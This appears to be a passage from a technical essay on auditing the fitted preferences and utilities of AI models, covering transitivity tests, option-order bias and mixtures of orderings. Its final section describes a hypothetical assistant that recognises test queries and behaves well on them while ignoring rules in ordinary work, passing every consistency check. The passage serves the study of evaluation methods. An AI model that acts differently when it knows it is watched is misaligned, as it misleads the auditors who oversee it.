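Held-out prediction tests the model on queries that were not used to fit it. The observer should hold out all of the answers to a query, because fitting on some of them and predicting the rest tests little more than whether the agent repeats itself. If the observer chose the fitted queries adaptively, the held-out queries should come from a separate random sample.

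A single utility function often predicts a language model's held-out choices well. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 500 outcomes to the choices of 23 models. They started with random pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. This gave higher accuracy than the same number of random pairs. Accuracy on held-out choices rose steadily with model scale. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted utilities of seven more recent models predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for each model.

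These scores count only whether the fitted model predicts the right favourite. By that measure, the single set of weights in the table above makes no mistakes about the two-mode assistant, because its predicted probability is on the correct side of one half in every query that has a favourite. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual choices, would show the error in those probabilities.

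Predictive accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can supply reliable preference weights for healthcare planning. They asked two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model to choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. In each pair, one plan had shorter waits and the other needed fewer staffed hours. Each model answered from the viewpoint of a patient, a physician and an operations manager. For the smaller model, the fitted weights predicted 86 to 90 per cent of choices on 31 held-out pairs, but a rule that always predicted the first plan listed did exactly as well.

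For the larger model, including waiting times and hours clearly improved the Brier score in the patient role (from 0.170 to 0.095) and the operations role. The result for the physician was inconclusive, so the attributes demonstrably mattered in only two of the six cases. Both models ran with reasoning switched off, and they may be less sensitive to position with it on.

### Option order and wording

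Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model's choice depends on the order of the options, it is often indifferent between them. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split between the options, which improved held-out accuracy for many models.

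Indifference does not explain every case. Boresta and colleagues added pairs in which one plan had shorter waits and fewer staffed hours. The smaller Qwen model chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 answers, and each time the better plan was listed second. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, most models largely satisfied the axioms of utility theory but favoured options in a particular position when the options were nearly identical. The models with the strongest position bias also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives most.

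Averaging over orders can also distort the size of a preference. Suppose being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds and being listed second subtracts 3. A utility difference of 1 then gives choice probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 in the two orders. Their average is 0.55, or log-odds of only 0.2. A utility difference of 3 gives average log-odds of 1.09, so a preference three times as strong looks more than five times as strong. Fitting a separate weight for position avoids this if position has the same effect in every query.

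To test whether the presentation of a choice affects the fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same choices in seven languages, with different phrasings, punctuation and option labels, and with long software logs placed before the questions. The utilities correlated strongly across all versions. But a correlation cannot detect a change of scale. If the logs had doubled the noise in every choice, the fitted utilities would have halved and still correlated perfectly with the originals.

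*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, set its pass marks before the analysis, including a requirement that a model give the same answer in at least 95 per cent of repeats at temperature zero. It also included one framing that should change the ranking, asking which film suits an audience instead of which is better. Without such a contrast, an observer cannot tell whether a model has a stable preference or is ignoring the question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent coherence of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them.

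### Strong stochastic transitivity

The next check does not require the logit rule. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the agent picks option i over option j. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition

if pᵢⱼ ≥ ½ and pⱼₖ ≥ ½, then pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ).

Strong stochastic transitivity requires pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) whenever pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ are both at least ½. It holds if the choice probability is an increasing function of the utility difference and the function is the same for every pair. The utility gap between i and k is then the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as either. The logit rule and normal noise with equal variances both satisfy the condition. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, which applies these tests to roundworms choosing between smells, lists two weaker versions.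 Moderate transitivity replaces the maximum with the minimum, and weak transitivity requires only pᵢₖ ≥ ½.

The two-mode assistant fails the strong version. For example, suppose one plan saves no time and breaks no rules, a second saves 2 minutes and breaks one rule, and a third saves 4 minutes and breaks two. The assistant picks the first over the second 61 per cent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. The strong version therefore requires it to pick the first over the third at least 61 per cent of the time, but it does so only 56 per cent of the time. Detecting a gap this small would take several hundred answers per pair, many more than the test of the logit model needed.

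*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests a ranking of seven moral principles differently. Its lenient model requires each choice to agree with one fixed order at least half the time, and its strict model at least 90 per cent. An agent that follows the logit rule perfectly would fail the strict model if it were nearly indifferent between any two principles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong transitivity in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

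Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average share of wins. For every three items i, j and k, ranked in that order, they calculate the shortfall max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, set it to zero if it is negative, and average the results. Sampling error alone makes this average positive, so they compare it with averages from simulated data. They fit an increasing curve of any shape that predicts each choice from the difference in win shares, simulate 1,000 data sets from it, and count how many have an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

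They rejected a single noisy ordering in nearly all cases, including when they analysed each wording and order separately. With so many comparisons, even a trivial departure is statistically significant, and the violations varied widely in size. The typical excess over the benchmark was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The benchmark is also approximate because it uses win shares in place of utilities, which Chawla and colleagues justify only when the utilities are close together, but this seems unlikely to explain violations of several percentage points.

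They rejected a single ordering with the same noise for every item. They list Mazeika and colleagues' model among those that make this assumption, but it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.1 for the others. The agent almost always picks B over C but picks A over C only 75 per cent of the time, which violates strong transitivity. The model always satisfies moderate transitivity, because the noise in comparing A with C is never larger than the noise in the other two comparisons added together. A test of moderate transitivity would therefore be more relevant to Mazeika and colleagues' fits.

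Their own test counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas coin flips would produce 25 per cent. But their outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and options that far apart rarely produce cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation* makes a stricter comparison by also counting the cycles that a simulated Bradley-Terry agent with the fitted utilities would produce.

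### Comparing the logit rule with other noise

Once a test rejects the model, the observer can try others and compare how well they predict held-out queries. A close fit to the fitted data is not enough to choose between models, because one with more parameters can nearly always fit those data more closely. For example, a logit model in which the agent flips a coin in half of its choices can exactly match three rows of the first table (P, Q and the three violations for nothing). But it predicts a 25 per cent chance that the two-mode assistant will accept two violations for 4 minutes, when the true chance is 44 per cent.

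Chawla and colleagues compared three models: the plain logit model, a logit model with coin flips, and a mixture. In the mixture, the probability that the agent picks i over j is

pᵢⱼ = Σₘ πₘ [αₘ/2 + (1 − αₘ) σ(uᵢₘ − uⱼₘ)].

Each choice uses ordering m with probability πₘ. Given that ordering, the agent picks an option by coin flip with probability αₘ and otherwise follows the logit rule with utilities uᵢₘ. The study allowed up to five orderings. Because a mixture does not have the concave likelihood of the plain model, the study sampled from a Bayesian posterior instead of searching for a single peak.

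They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The mixture matched or beat both alternatives in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes, it found more than one ordering for five of the seven models, but the extra orderings have weak support because they improved predictions little or not at all.

Before fitting real data, Chawla and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known orderings from simulated choices. Recovery was almost perfect with one ordering. They describe it as faithful for up to four, although they simulated only one, two, three and five. With five, the method recovered the main ordering well but the minor ones less accurately, and it underestimated the share of coin flips. It also failed when many orderings were similar or when coin flips dominated. Two of the fits to real models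 gave an effective number of orderings close to 4.9. Recovery was worst in this range, and the cap of five may have held the estimates down.

The simulated choices also came from the mixture model itself, so the exercise cannot show what the method would report for a different kind of agent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items. The fits pool the four wordings and both orders, so some of the apparent orderings may be reactions to a particular wording.

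### Noise, several orderings or no stable objective

There are three ways to interpret an inconsistent set of choices. Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistency as noise around one set of utilities. They point out that larger models are more consistent, and that linear readouts of their internal activity predict their utilities better. Chawla and colleagues argue that a model absorbs the incompatible values of millions of writers and many annotators, and samples from those values. A more sceptical reading is that, on some topics, a model has no stable objective and responds to accidental features of each query.

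If several orderings caused the inconsistency, the models that violate transitivity most should have the most orderings. The results do not follow that pattern closely.

| Model and task | Excess violation of strong transitivity (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, car dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
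| Gemma 4 31B, car dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, car dilemmas | 2.6 | 3.86 |

In three of these cases, Chawla and colleagues rejected a single ordering, but the mixture they then fitted contained only one. Something other than multiple orderings must have caused those violations.

The factual tasks also give a reason not to treat every ordering as a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and reserve the term plural values for moral and aesthetic questions. There is a better case for interpreting the orderings as values in the human answers to the car dilemmas, which came from many people. Children and pregnant women were favored in the main ordering, and doctors and executives in a smaller one.

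The contrast between noise and several orderings is less sharp than it sounds. An agent that follows the logit rule draws new noise for each choice and so ranks the options afresh every time. It is already a mixture of orderings, and the dispute is about whether they scatter around one centre or several. Both versions imply a condition that some agents would fail. In any single ordering that puts A above B and B above C, A is also above C, so averaging over orderings gives

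P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that for up to five options, inequalities of this form fully describe the choice probabilities that mixtures of orderings can produce. If the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability two thirds. This is a cycle, but the left-hand side is 1, so the inequality holds. If A is instead preferred to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.9, and A to C with 0.6, there is no cycle, but the left-hand side is 1.2, so no mixture can produce these probabilities.

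*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* identifies two sources of cycles: different motives within one test, and values that are truly circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The inequality can distinguish clear cases of the two. An error-free agent with circular values would score 2. Unstable preferences can still satisfy the inequality, which *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used to test people with that brain injury.

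Passing the inequality does not show that there are several orderings, because the logit rule passes too. To detect several orderings, the observer needs to check whether answers are correlated. If the two-mode assistant stays in one mode throughout a conversation, two separate choices equivalent to query P will agree 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an assistant with one set of weights. The test is imperfect because a model may copy its earlier answer. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. The observer could also fit the orderings to choices under one wording and check whether they predict choices under another.

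On present evidence, the single-utility model with equal noise is wrong for most of the AI models and tasks that Chawla and colleagues examined, though the number of orderings remains uncertain. Whether it fits may also depend on the topic. Qwen 3.6 35B was almost perfectly consistent about city populations but exceeded the benchmark by 8.6 points on the car dilemmas. An auditor therefore has to test consistency on the topic of interest.

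### Predicting behaviour outside the queries

A utility function that predicts an agent's new choices between options may still fail to predict its other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These questions still test only choices, but an objective should also affect how an agent carries out tasks.

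*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this by offering seven models rewards based on their earlier choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if the work was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own preference ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promises.

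Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote their essays raised the win rate.

The controls strengthen this result. When the models were told to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Work by models called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent against work with no stated cause, so the models took some account of consequences.

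The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may not have expected extra effort to affect the prize. The harmful-cause result weakens this explanation but does not refute it, since training to avoid harm could produce that result without any belief about the sponsor. The study also did not include the latest frontier models. It cites work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict some behaviour that resembles choosing, but their effect on effort remains unproven.

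The format of the questions also affects the measured gap between what a model endorses and what it does. *Mind the Gap* reports that letting models answer "equal" or "it depends" to abstract questions about values makes the resulting ranking match their forced choices in concrete scenarios much more closely. When the scenarios also allow neutral answers, many models choose them nearly every time, and the correlation between the ranking and the scenario choices falls to zero or below. Part of the reported gap therefore comes from forcing an answer where a model has no clear preference.

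### Agents that recognise a test

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people tend to state ideals or socially desirable answers when asked about their preferences, and predicts that models trained on human text will do the same. An agent may therefore express different preferences when questioned than it acts on elsewhere, even if it has no plan to deceive. The checks in this section would miss this difference, whatever its cause, if they use only queries that the agent recognises as such.

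Suppose an assistant has weights (0.5, −2) when it recognises a query and (0.5, 0) otherwise. Its answers follow the logit rule exactly, so it passes the tests of fit, order and transitivity, and the estimate converges on (0.5, −2), even though the assistant ignores rules in ordinary work. This is the rank problem again, because a separate attribute for rules broken under questioning would equal the number of rules broken in every query the assistant recognises. The data therefore determine only the sum of the weights on these two attributes.

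The missing rows have to come from choices that the agent does not recognise as a test, such as decisions recorded during real work or queries hidden inside ordinary tasks. If those choices differ from the open answers under otherwise comparable options and circumstances, the observer knows that recognition matters. If they agree, either the objective is the same in both settings or the agent recognised the hidden queries too. Both explanations fit the choices, as with the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so the observer needs other evidence of what the agent noticed.
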